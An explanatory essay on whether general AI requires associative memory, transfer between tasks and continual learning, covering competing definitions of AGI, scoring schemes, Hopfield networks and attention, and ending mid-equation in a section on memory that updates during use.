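# Must AI master associative memory and transfer before it reaches general intelligence?

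## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system with the range and level of human mental ability, though people disagree about how high to set that bar. Some researchers hold that nobody will build one until machines can connect what they learned in one task to another and keep building on it. People do this all day without noticing, but these researchers claim that today's systems mostly do not.

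The usual illustration of transfer is a person who knows many board games. They start a new game well ahead of someone new to board games, because they already suspect that the centre of the board matters and that losing a piece now may help later. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses himself as the example in a short clip, *Demis Hassabis: Transfer learning is key to AGI*. He describes meeting an unfamiliar game and applying rules of thumb from all the others at once. He calls moving knowledge into a totally new domain "the key to actually general intelligence" and adds that no machine can currently do it. The clip is undated, so that last remark is not evidence about the systems of 2026.

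Hassabis also suggests that to make such a move, the learner might need conceptual knowledge without the perceptual details of the setting where they learned it. For example, a chess player who has stored "control the centre" only as a fact about four particular squares can't use it in a game played on hexagons, but could if they had stored it as a fact about mobility.

His account of what is missing has changed. Mind Matters' *Deep Learning won't solve AI* (2018) quoted him as saying that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was "definitely not enough", and that AGI needed another half-dozen or dozen breakthroughs. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, a January 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he put the number at "one or two". His candidates were continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context, and better long-term reasoning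 and planning, and he no longer listed transfer by name.

### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Most of the argument is about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what text comes next. The numbers that determine the calculation are called weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

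Engineers set the weights by training. They feed the network a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A training program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Further rounds of training reward helpful answers and correct solutions. Then the engineers freeze the weights and release the model.

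From that point on, only the context varies, meaning the instructions, documents and conversation available to the model while it works. The output is some function f(θ, c) of the weights θ, which change only during training, and the context c. If a user mentions on Monday that her firm's financial year ends in June, the model can use that fact for the rest of the conversation. In a new conversation on Tuesday, it can't use the fact unless another program has saved the sentence and added it to the context.

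Much of what vendors sell as memory is pasting of this kind. Garry Tan of the investment firm Y Combinator made this point to Hassabis in an April 2026 interview, published in Korean as OKKY's *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools, mostly run on an unchanged model with an added procedure that tidies up memories and feeds them back. Tan called this a stopgap, and Hassabis agreed. In January, Hassabis had told Kantrowitz that he wanted something deeper than data in the context window, something that "actually changes the model over time", and that nobody had worked out how to do this.

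In 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese transcript of another interview, Hassabis says that simply making the context longer is wasteful, because it loads in everything when only a small part is worth keeping. He says the hard part is picking out the useful information and adding it to existing knowledge without overwriting what is there. He compares this to sleep, when the brain replays the day's events and combines them with what it already knows.

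### Recall by resemblance

An associative memory retrieves an item from a partial or related cue. For example, a person can recall a whole song from three notes, or a kitchen from a smell. In contrast, a computer normally fetches an item by its address, which specifies where it is stored.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, described what such a memory might provide in a short essay for the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank. Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1994 doctorate on associative processing and a term as the institute's president in 2009–2010. The essay starts with a problem in 1980s AI. Programs ran slower the more facts they held, whereas people tend to get faster as they learn more. Hall's explanation is that the brain has, in effect, one processor per memory. On this account, a person shown a potted plant compares it with everything they remember at once, rather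 than computing a key and looking it up, and recalls the aspidistra in Aunt Suzie's hallway.

Hall then supposes that most memories are of actions, each stored as a triple: a situation, an action and the situation that resulted. Take a cook with the memory (milk on a high flame, walk away, milk boils over). From a large stock of such triples, one matching operation yields several abilities:

- To recognise something, match what is in view against what is stored.
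- To predict, search on the situation and the action, and read off the result. Milk on a high flame plus walking away gives a mess.
- To plan, search on the situation and the result one wants, and take the action from the best match.
- To generalise, notice that whenever somebody did *a*, *b* followed.
- To model a longer course of events, chain the predictions, so that each result serves as the next situation.

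The essay estimates the computing power that matching requires. If one comparison takes a million operations and has to finish in a tenth of a second, each stored concept needs ten million operations a second. A workstation of the time could handle about 1,000 concepts and a graphics processor about 100,000. Hall expected a processor of the same price to handle ten million concepts by 2020, a number he put in the human range. That would take a hundred trillion operations a second, and data-centre chips have since passed that rate. Hall partly blamed slow matching for the failure of an earlier attempt called case-based reasoning, but it would explain little of a similar failure today.

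Hall said the scheme still needed a larger architecture around it, a way to solve analogies (*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?) and a way to find useful representations. The last two matter a good deal here. Matching finds the aspidistra because the plant in view looks like the plant in memory. It will not find a connection between two things that look nothing alike unless the memory stores them in a form that shows what they share. Hassabis's demand for conceptual knowledge amounts to the same requirement.

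### Connecting, transferring, continuing

Cross-task association means connecting knowledge gained in one task or field to a problem in another without being told that the two are related. A talk abstract on the seminar site World Wide gives the example of a cook who knows some mathematics and sees that a vinaigrette is a ratio of fat to acid. The connection isn't obvious from the ingredients, and nobody prompts the cook to look for it. Asking someone how ratios apply to salad dressing would give away the connection, which is the difficult part of the answer.

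Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by earlier learning on another. To measure it, take two otherwise identical learners, let one of them learn task A first, give both the same practice on task B, and compare:

transfer from A to B = (score on B after learning A) − (score on B without A)

Transfer can be negative, meaning that earlier learning makes performance on a new task worse. A British driver in France still benefits from years of driving skill, but the habit of looking the wrong way for traffic is dangerous there. Near transfer is between similar tasks, such as two card games, and far transfer is between dissimilar ones, such as chess and business negotiation. A high score on a new task is not transfer if the learner would have scored as well without learning the earlier task.

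Continual learning is learning that goes on after deployment and builds on earlier learning without erasing it. A new employee does this for months, learning, for example, which customers pay late. Researchers often use the term for something weaker. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues point out in *Cumulative Learning?* that work called "lifelong", "perpetual" or "continual" learning concerns tasks that arrive one after another, and that many of these systems still alternate between learning and use phases. They also observe that such systems usually receive a signal when a new task starts. People rarely get such a signal in everyday life, where it can be unclear whether playing tennis against a child is a different task from playing against Roger Federer, or whether squash is a different task from tennis.

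Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network's weights are trained on something new. It happens because the same weights serve many tasks, and training on a new task adjusts them for that task without accounting for the damage to others. Thórisson and colleagues explain that engineers can freeze the weights that matter for old tasks, or keep retraining on old material alongside the new, but both remedies run into limits of space and time as tasks accumulate. The network has to be plastic enough to take in new knowledge and stable enough to keep what it has.

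Opinions differ on how serious catastrophic forgetting is. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), calls it "totally curable" on Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously, so the remark reflects his business plans as well as his scientific judgement.

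### One claim, three abilities

The original claim involves connecting stored facts, transferring skill between tasks, and learning from new experience. People who make the claim often treat these three separate abilities as one. For example, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026), a French news report on Hassabis's latest forecast, explains continual learning by saying that a human learns from an experience and then reuses the lesson in other situations. This explanation combines learning with transfer, but a person can remember a lesson for life without ever applying it elsewhere.

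The board-game player happens to show all three in a single week, which is part of why the example is persuasive, but each still needs its own test.

| Ability | In the board-game case | What a test has to check | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting stored facts | Noticing, unprompted, that the new game's auction works like bidding in bridge | Questions that need two facts learned separately, with no hint that they belong together | A ready-made answer somewhere in the training data |
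| Transferring skill | Playing the first game better than a newcomer to games | Learners with and without the earlier task, after equal practice on the new one | A high score that owes nothing to the earlier task |
| Learning from new experience | Playing better next week, and no worse at chess | Scores on new and old tasks once the teaching material has left the context | Saved notes put back into the context, if one thinks they should not count |

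An AI system can show retention without showing transfer. TechRadar's *DeepMind's new AI learns like a human* describes a system that played ten Atari video games in random order, spending several days on each, and reached human level on about seven. It learned the games in sequence without losing what it had learned before, which is evidence of retention. But on a single game it did worse than an ordinary network. James Kirkpatrick of DeepMind said the team had not shown that learning the games in sequence helped the system learn them better, so the experiment gave no evidence of transfer.

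The reverse case is more familiar. A language model with frozen weights can apply what it learned in training to a problem nobody has posed before, yet retain nothing of the exchange an hour later. Some people with severe amnesia can similarly reason with what they knew before their injury but can't remember what happened that morning. Skill can also carry over without any conscious connecting of facts. For example, a tennis player who takes up squash moves well on the first day without recalling anything in particular.

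The split also helps people see when they are arguing about different problems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that hold so much knowledge had made so few discoveries by combining it, which is a question about connecting stored facts. His separate argument that models cannot learn on the job is about new experience, so an answer to the first does not settle the second.

The three abilities in the claim can be measured separately, though a system that passes a test of each might still fail a task that needs all three at once. Thórisson and colleagues list more than a dozen dimensions of learning, and they put bringing relevant knowledge to bear, using knowledge in new contexts, and accepting new information over time in separate groups. But they warn that the dimensions are not fully independent, and they think it infeasible to combine mechanisms built on incompatible foundations.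 In their view, a general intelligence needs a single process that integrates each new piece of information into one body of knowledge. That is a reasonable objection to splitting the claim, and they may well be right about how to build such a machine.

### The competing view

Other researchers think models are already gaining these abilities as they improve, or that saved notes and longer contexts can serve the same purpose without changing the model's weights. Still others expect unreliability, weak perception or poor long-range planning to delay AGI longer than any failure of memory or transfer. Hassabis takes a position between these views. In the April interview, according to OKKY, he said there was a roughly even chance that AGI needs one or two big new ideas beyond extensions of known methods.

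## Deciding what counts as AGI and what "necessary" means

Any claim about what AGI needs, including Hassabis's even odds, depends on what the person making it counts as AGI, and people often leave that out. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed everyone to the "AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. According to 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), the ARC Prize team, which ran one of the model's most striking tests, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) accepts the test results and calls the model "Proto-AGI".

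### Four kinds of definition

One kind of definition counts the tasks a system can do. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", from 2023, grades systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that this framework put leading language models at the first level, "Emerging AGI", and that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people mean by the term. Definitions like this don't settle which humans to compare systems with, which tasks to include, or how much effort and outside help to allow. They also ignore how a system acquired its skills, so a model that engineers had somehow trained on every task in advance would qualify without learning anything afterwards, unless some of the tasks themselves involve learning.

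Another kind of definition is based on what a system could learn to do. Most people can't operate a crane, but most could learn, and on this view that capacity makes them generally intelligent. Some form of learning is therefore part of the definition.

OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention memory. A system that failed at every job requiring months of accumulated knowledge could still qualify if those jobs made up less than half of economically valuable work. The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, poor robotic hands might delay AGI longer than poor memory would.

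Finally, one can list the abilities of the human mind and check a system against each. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers this to DeepMind's criterion of a "wide range" of tasks, which he finds vague.

The same evidence can lead to different verdicts depending on the definition of AGI. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks against each kind of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under the definition based on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the list of abilities and efficiency of learning. It could not be judged under the economic definition, which requires evidence that the systems can replace workers. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are open to argument, but another scorer would probably also find that the definitions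 disagree.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

The best-known definition based on learning is in AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a learner uses its priors and experience to pick up new skills, counting only tasks that people value and that are partly uncertain. Priors are what the learner has before it starts. Chollet objects that developers can get a high score on ordinary tests by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. A chess program that wins after millions of games has shown skill, but it may have learned very inefficiently.

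In outline, each task contributes the following to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet measures the last three quantities by the length of computer programs. Write H(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) for the length when y comes free. Let S be the shortest program that does the task well enough in new situations, T the shortest program that does best on the training situations, and L the learner before training. Then:

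- Generalisation difficulty is H(S | T, L) ÷ H(S). It is the share of the solution that the learner could get neither from its starting knowledge nor from the simplest way of doing well in training.
- Priors are [H(S) − H(S | L)] ÷ H(S), the share of the solution already present in the learner.
- Experience adds up, step by step, the relevant information that was new to the learner, again as a share of H(S). If a slow learner fails to absorb something the first time, it counts again when it comes round.

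In a game whose shortest good solution is 1,000 bits long, two learners might both start with 100 of those bits, so their priors are 0.1. The generalisation difficulty is 0.3 for both. The quick learner reaches the required skill after 600 bits of relevant information and scores 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 0.6), or about 0.43. The slow learner needs 1,300 bits, because it has to see much of the material more than once, and scores 0.3 ÷ (0.1 + 1.3), or about 0.21. They play equally well, but the quick learner is twice as intelligent on this measure. A third system with the whole solution built in scores zero, because its generalisation difficulty is zero. The full formula averages over possible courses of training and over tasks, and gives more weight to tasks that people value. Nobody can apply it exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program, so researchers use tests based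 on the same idea.

For simplicity, Chollet assumes that the learner starts every new task with only its built-in priors. He says the scheme could readily extend to lifelong learning, but as it stands a system could get a top score without carrying anything from one task to the next. So the most influential definition based on learning requires fast learning within a task, but not transfer between tasks or memory of old ones.

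Chollet's definition also sets no threshold for AGI. He thinks general intelligence is a matter of degree and always relative to some range of tasks, even in humans. People are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points, for example, but they do worse than a trivial rule of thumb at finding the longest route. To get a threshold from his definition, one has to add a comparison with humans on tasks that humans care about.

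*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. An elderly judge who decides hard cases well but struggles with new software is an awkward example for Chollet. He would answer that the judge's skill is the product of earlier intelligence. That answer is consistent with his definition, but most people don't use the word that way.

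### Ten abilities and a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of abilities. Under its definition, an AGI must at least match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and the level of each. To make this testable, Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up from a century of mental tests. The theory relies on factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The result is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow ones below those. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which maps the two lists onto each other.

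That leaves ten abilities, each worth 10 points. The sum is the AGI score, and 100% means AGI.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
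| Working memory | Holding and changing information in use | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what recent experience taught | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
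| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The tests behind the zeros for memory storage have strict conditions. The tester must ask the questions in a new session with external tools switched off. In one test, the AI meets several fictional people, goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then has to say which person was the botanist. In another, somebody teaches it a made-up cipher with a name and, after 48 hours' worth of experience, asks it to encrypt a message. Tests like these, in which the AI has to link previously unrelated things, fall under "associative memory" and carry 4 of the 10 points. Remembering the gist of stories and events carries 3, and recalling things word for word carries 3.

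These tests cover only part of the original claim. Linking a face to a name on instruction is very different from noticing, unprompted, that a vinaigrette is a ratio. Transfer between tasks is not listed separately among the ten. Even a perfect storage score might not show continual learning. In the blog post *Continual Learning*, Henning distinguishes a system that stores experiences from one that learns from them, refining what it knows and applying it more widely. A system that stored everything perfectly but never improved at anything would do well on most of the memory tests.

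The scores are also getting old. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Anyone can grade a newer model using the published descriptions, but the official 57% describes a 2025 model. Reasoning and vision have very probably improved since then. Whether the memory storage score is still zero depends partly on whether the grader counts a model's saved notes as an external tool.

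### What a zero does to the total

Memory storage counts for 10% of the total score and the other nine abilities for the remaining 90%, so a system that gets zero on memory storage can't score above 90%, however well it does on the others.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use a score above 95% as their practical threshold for AGI. (Khoja is a co-author of the definition.) A system with all 90 of the other points still needs at least 5 of the 10 memory points to reach 95%. Each point it loses elsewhere means it needs one more from memory, so a system with 87 other points needs 8. Memory storage is therefore necessary for AGI on this definition.

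Associative memory carries 4 points, so a system with none of it and full marks on everything else would score 96% and pass. It would be necessary only if the threshold were higher than 96%.

All of this depends on the weights and on the division into ten abilities. If memory storage were worth 5 points instead of 10, a system with no memory storage could reach 95%. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, another co-author, has published a catalogue in which long-term storage and retrieval form a single ability, according to *A minimal dynamical model*. Merging them would leave nine abilities worth about 11 points each. If storage made up half of the merged ability, a zero in storage would cap the score at about 94.4%, just short of the threshold.

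The same arithmetic applies to abilities that few people would call essential. Auditory processing carries 10 points, so an AI that can't process sound also can't reach 95%. A deaf mathematician couldn't reach it either, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

### Whether to average at all

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten abilities equally out of what they call "agnosticism", without claiming that the abilities matter equally. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other tests, but the same may not hold for AI, so they gave it no extra weight. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that the total score can mislead. For example, a system could score 90% with zero for memory storage, and it would have a form of amnesia. They recommend looking at the whole profile of scores.

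Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to using an ordinary average because it lets strength in mathematics make up for having no memory. Fourati instead raises each ability's score to a power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. On Fourati's figures, GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average (an earlier figure than the current 57%), 16% at p = 0, and practically nothing at p = −1. Averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

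The stricter averages make memory look far more urgent. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed, the ordinary average would rise by 3 percentage points, while the geometric mean would go from 16% to the mid-50s. But the 16% is partly an artefact of how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a thousand times larger, and still tiny, GPT-5's geometric mean would double. Fourati is right that an average can hide a crippling weakness, but the 24%, like the 57%, depends on how one chooses to combine the scores.

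### Four meanings of "necessary"

Somebody who says that AGI needs associative memory or transfer could mean at least four things, and different evidence would refute each.

They may mean that it is necessary by definition, as three sides are for a triangle. Experiments can't refute this claim, but a careful reading of the definition can. The arithmetic above, for example, shows that a 95% score doesn't require associative memory. One can also accept the arithmetic but reject the definition for omitting something important or, as with hearing, requiring something unimportant.

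A much bolder claim is that no possible system could be generally intelligent without the ability. A single counterexample would refute it, even an impractical one. One candidate is a table that holds a good reply to every possible course of a task lasting up to a year. Nobody could build it, but it would do the task without learning anything or connecting any two facts. If AGI means doing tasks, neither ability is necessary in this sense, though a defender of the claim could reply that looking up everything that has happened so far is itself a kind of memory. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't help the defender much, because it describes human minds and doesn't show what every mind must have. As Henning notes, it describes how people's test scores vary together but doesn't explain why.

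Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, lists three properties that any bridge to AGI "must possess", but leaves the sense of "must" open. One property is the ability to change its own structure to suit the problem. Kriuk complains that a large language model remains a language model even when a problem is better suited to a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions). If "must" covers every possible system, the argument fails, since the model could write the decision tree as a program and run it. Kriuk might mean only that current methods will stall without this property, which is more plausible but would need evidence about those methods.

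In the third sense, "necessary" means necessary on the present engineering path. Khoja and Hiscott make this kind of claim when they say that long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, while ordinary research and engineering can probably close the other gaps. To refute it, somebody would have to reach the chosen standard through ordinary improvements to existing methods. Short of that, steady progress on month-long tasks by models with frozen weights would count against it, and a long stall that researchers could trace to memory would count in its favour. The chosen standard must not already award points for memory, because the claim would then become one in the first sense, which no engineering result could refute.

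Finally, the ability may only be helpful, meaning that AGI would come sooner or cost less with it. A test would compare two similar systems at the same cost, one with the ability and one without. If the system with the ability learns no faster and does no better, the claim is wrong for systems of that kind. This is the easiest of the four claims to support, and people often use evidence for it to argue for a stronger one. For example, if a coding agent works faster once it can remember last week's mistakes, memory is helpful, but the agent may still have been able to finish without it.

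### Agreeing on every fact

Suppose a company releases a system with frozen weights that keeps notes in files. Amira and Tom both study it and agree that it runs without supervision and outperforms people at 60% of economically valuable work. They also agree that with its files switched off, it scores zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else, for a total of 90%.

Amira uses OpenAI's definition, so she counts the system as AGI and concludes that AGI never needed memory in the weights. Tom uses the ability list with the 95% threshold, and he says the system isn't AGI because it lacks memory. More testing won't settle their disagreement, because each can already predict the results. If they stop using the word "AGI" and ask whether the system could run a firm's accounts for a year without retraining, they will give the same answer.

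Amira and Tom can't always avoid the word "AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. But if a contract used that definition, payment would depend on profit rather than on Amira's measure of work or Tom's score.

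## How neural networks store and recall by association

Current AI already has associative memory. Neural networks have retrieved items from partial cues for decades, and a large language model does so many times for every word it produces. Any associative ability that AI still lacks must be narrower than associative memory in general.

### The Hopfield network

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that can restore a damaged pattern. It has N units, each of which is either +1 or −1, and a weight for every pair of units. A pattern is one setting of all the units, such as a black-and-white picture with one unit for each square. The storage rule, which Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025) explain in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, sets the weight between units i and j to

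w(i, j) = (1/N) × the sum, over all stored patterns, of (value of i) × (value of j)

The weight between two units is positive if they usually have the same value in the stored patterns and negative if they usually differ. All the patterns are stored in these same weights, so no pattern has its own location.

To recall a pattern, the network starts with its units set to the cue and updates them one at a time in random order. Each update multiplies the value of every other unit by its weight to the chosen unit and adds up the results. The chosen unit becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The process stops when no unit changes any more.

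Suppose the picture has two rows of four squares, and black counts as +1. Pattern A has a black top row and a white bottom row. Pattern B has black first and third columns. The network stores both patterns, then receives pattern A with the top-left square wrongly white.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
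| Pattern B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Damaged cue | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Weight to square 1 | | 0 | +¼ | 0 | 0 | −¼ | 0 | −¼ |
| Weight × cue | | 0 | +¼ | 0 | 0 | +¼ | 0 | +¼ |

The bottom row adds up to ¾, which is positive, so square 1 turns black. The totals for the other seven squares already agree with their colours, so nothing else changes and the network has recovered pattern A.

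Hopfield also showed why the process has to stop. He gave each state of the network an energy:

E = −½ × the sum, over all i and j, of w(i, j) × (value of i) × (value of j)

When a unit changes, the energy changes by −(change in the unit) × (its total input). A unit changes only to match the sign of its input, so every change lowers the energy. In the example, square 1 rises by 2 with an input of ¾, and the energy drops from −1.5 to −3. Because there are finitely many states, the network must eventually stop changing. The stored patterns are like the bottoms of valleys, and the cue is like a ball released on a slope.

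Because the patterns share weights, they interfere with one another. When a network of N units is in one of its P stored patterns, each unit's input is the correct value plus noise from the other patterns, and Yampolskaya and Mehta show that this noise is typically about √(P/N) in size. For random patterns, the limit is about 0.138 patterns per unit if small errors are acceptable, so 1,000 units can hold about 138. At that load, the noise at first flips fewer than four units in a thousand. With many more patterns, those flips cause further flips and recall fails. The eight-square network exceeds this limit and works only because A and B agree on exactly half their squares and so don't interfere. Similar patterns are harder to recall than random ones, because a cue that fits one also fits the others. The network can also settle into a mixture of three stored patterns, which amounts to a false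 memory.

### From Hopfield's network to attention

A newer version holds far more. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, let the units take any value and keep the stored patterns as a list, x₁, x₂ and so on. The update compares the cue with every pattern on the list and returns a weighted sum:

new state = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …, where p = softmax(β × match scores)

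The match score of a pattern is its dot product with the cue, which is the sum of the products of their values at each position. Softmax multiplies each score by β, raises e to that power, and divides each result by the total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. A larger β gives the best match a larger share.

In the example, the damaged cue agrees with pattern A on seven squares and disagrees on one, for a score of 6. Its score with pattern B is −2. With β = 1, A gets more than 99.9% of the weight, and a single update restores it almost exactly. With β = 0.1, A gets 69% and B gets 31%, so the result is a blend of the two.

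The number of random patterns that this network can tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the patterns. With the settings of one of their examples, the guarantee that Ramsauer and colleagues proved covers only about 11 patterns of length 75, no better than the old rule. At length 300, the same formula gives about 100 million. However, the network has to keep all those patterns in full, whereas Hopfield's original stored them in a fixed set of weights.

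The new update turned out to be one that engineers were already using. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer, called attention and feed-forward. A transformer represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers. In an attention layer, it multiplies each list by three grids of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current word's query with the keys of the words so far and adds up their values in proportion to the match:

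output = softmax(query · keys ÷ √d) × values

Here d is the length of a key. In the sentence "Priya put the violin in its case and carried it outside", the query from "it" might match the key from "violin" best, so most of the output would come from the value for "violin".

| Modern Hopfield network | Attention |
|---|---|
| The cue | The query, from the current word |
| The stored patterns | The keys, from the words in the context |
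| Dot product of the cue with each pattern | Dot product of the query with each key |
| The setting β | 1 ÷ √d |
| Softmax of the scores | The same |
| Weighted sum of the stored patterns | Weighted sum of the values |

Only the last row needs an adjustment, because the Hopfield network returns the patterns it matched, while attention matches keys and returns values. Ramsauer and colleagues therefore multiply the result by one more grid of weights. Attention also updates only once, while the Hopfield network can repeat its update, but they prove that one update is normally enough when the stored patterns are well separated. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) adds that attention is a limiting case of a more general family of such networks.

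### How far the equivalence goes

In *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, Poggio (2026) thinks Hopfield gets too much credit. A classical Hopfield network completes a pattern from part of itself, whereas attention uses one thing to retrieve another, as when a face brings back a name. Older memory models did that too. In the 1970s Teuvo Kohonen stored pairs by adding up the products of their entries in a grid of weights, and attention without the softmax reduces to Kohonen's memory. Poggio prefers to trace attention back through his own work of 1975 and 1990, but his mathematical point is sound.

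Poggio extends the argument to the feed-forward layers. They also compare an input with a set of keys and return the associated values, but their keys are fixed during training instead of coming from the context. On this view, a transformer is little more than a stack of associative memories. As evidence, he cites small image classifiers in which researchers replaced both kinds of layer with units that respond according to the distance between the input and a stored example. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on three sets of images, and on the easiest set it fell from 75.6% to 75.1%.

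Poggio then makes a much larger claim, that associative memory is "the primitive operation from which intelligence emerges", from the first reflexes to the human cortex. He admits that part of this evolutionary account is speculative. The classifiers show that associative units can replace a transformer's layers, at least on small images, but they don't show that stacking enough of these units produces general intelligence. Every transformer since the first in 2017 has had attention, including many that could barely hold a conversation, so having the associative operation can't explain why some systems connect distant ideas and others don't.

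Attention comes close to the all-at-once matching in Hall's Foresight Institute essay, and it has the same weakness. The weight matrices that produce queries and keys determine what counts as similar, and they stay fixed after training. Attention can link a vinaigrette to a ratio only if these matrices give the two matching numbers.

### Recall from the context and recall from the weights

Attention retrieves only from the context, and it works differently from recall from the weights. While a model works, it keeps the keys and values of the text so far. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, classes this store as session memory.

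On one account, the weights work as a lookup table that returns "Paris" when given "France". *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) shows that a feed-forward layer can store a number of associations nearly proportional to its number of weights. But such a table links only items that appeared together in training. If one document names a shipyard as Ana's employer and another places the shipyard in Gdańsk, the table has no entry connecting Ana with Gdańsk. To connect them, the model needs two lookups, with the result of the first as the cue for the second.

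In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) worked out how large a transformer must be to answer questions that chain k relations, such as "mother of" and "wife of". With N people and R possible relations, a model that doesn't write out its intermediate answers needs either feed-forward layers whose width grows with N × R, or a list of numbers for each person whose length grows roughly as R to the power k. For ten relations and four steps, R to the power k is already 10,000. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, a single layer is enough, and the lists need to grow only with R × log N + k. Once the model has written "his wife is Ewa", for example, Ewa is in the context and the next lookup can start from her.

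That result supports the view that writing out their reasoning helps models combine facts. But the question about the wife's mother already names the steps, whereas the model would have to find them itself in cross-task association.

Weights can also store facts in a more useful form than a table. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a network of points in which many long paths led out from one centre. The training examples gave every link between neighbouring points and the complete routes to some of the endpoints. The models then had to produce the routes to other endpoints, having seen only the individual links of those routes. This should have been extremely hard to learn if the weights held only a table of neighbours, but the models succeeded even on very large networks of points.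 They had arranged the points as if on a map, with points on the same path close together even if no example had mentioned both. Transformers had previously failed at the same kind of puzzle, even on small networks, when researchers supplied the links in the context.

So a model's weights can connect facts that it learned separately. The evidence that this kind of storage supports reasoning without written steps comes only from symbolic puzzles, though, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe results in ordinary language as mixed. They also can't fully explain why the map forms, and they warn that it is less exact than a table and may produce false associations. Training doesn't guarantee that two particular facts will end up near each other, so researchers have to test trained models to find out how often they do.

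### Memories that change during use

Some researchers at Google have tried to give transformers a memory between the context and the fixed weights. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, put a small neural network inside the larger one and let its weights change while the model reads. For each new word, this inner network tries to produce the value from the key. The gradient of its error, which gives the direction and size of the correction, serves as a measure of surprise. Two equations then update the surprise S and the memory M:

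S(new) = η × S(old) − θ × gradient

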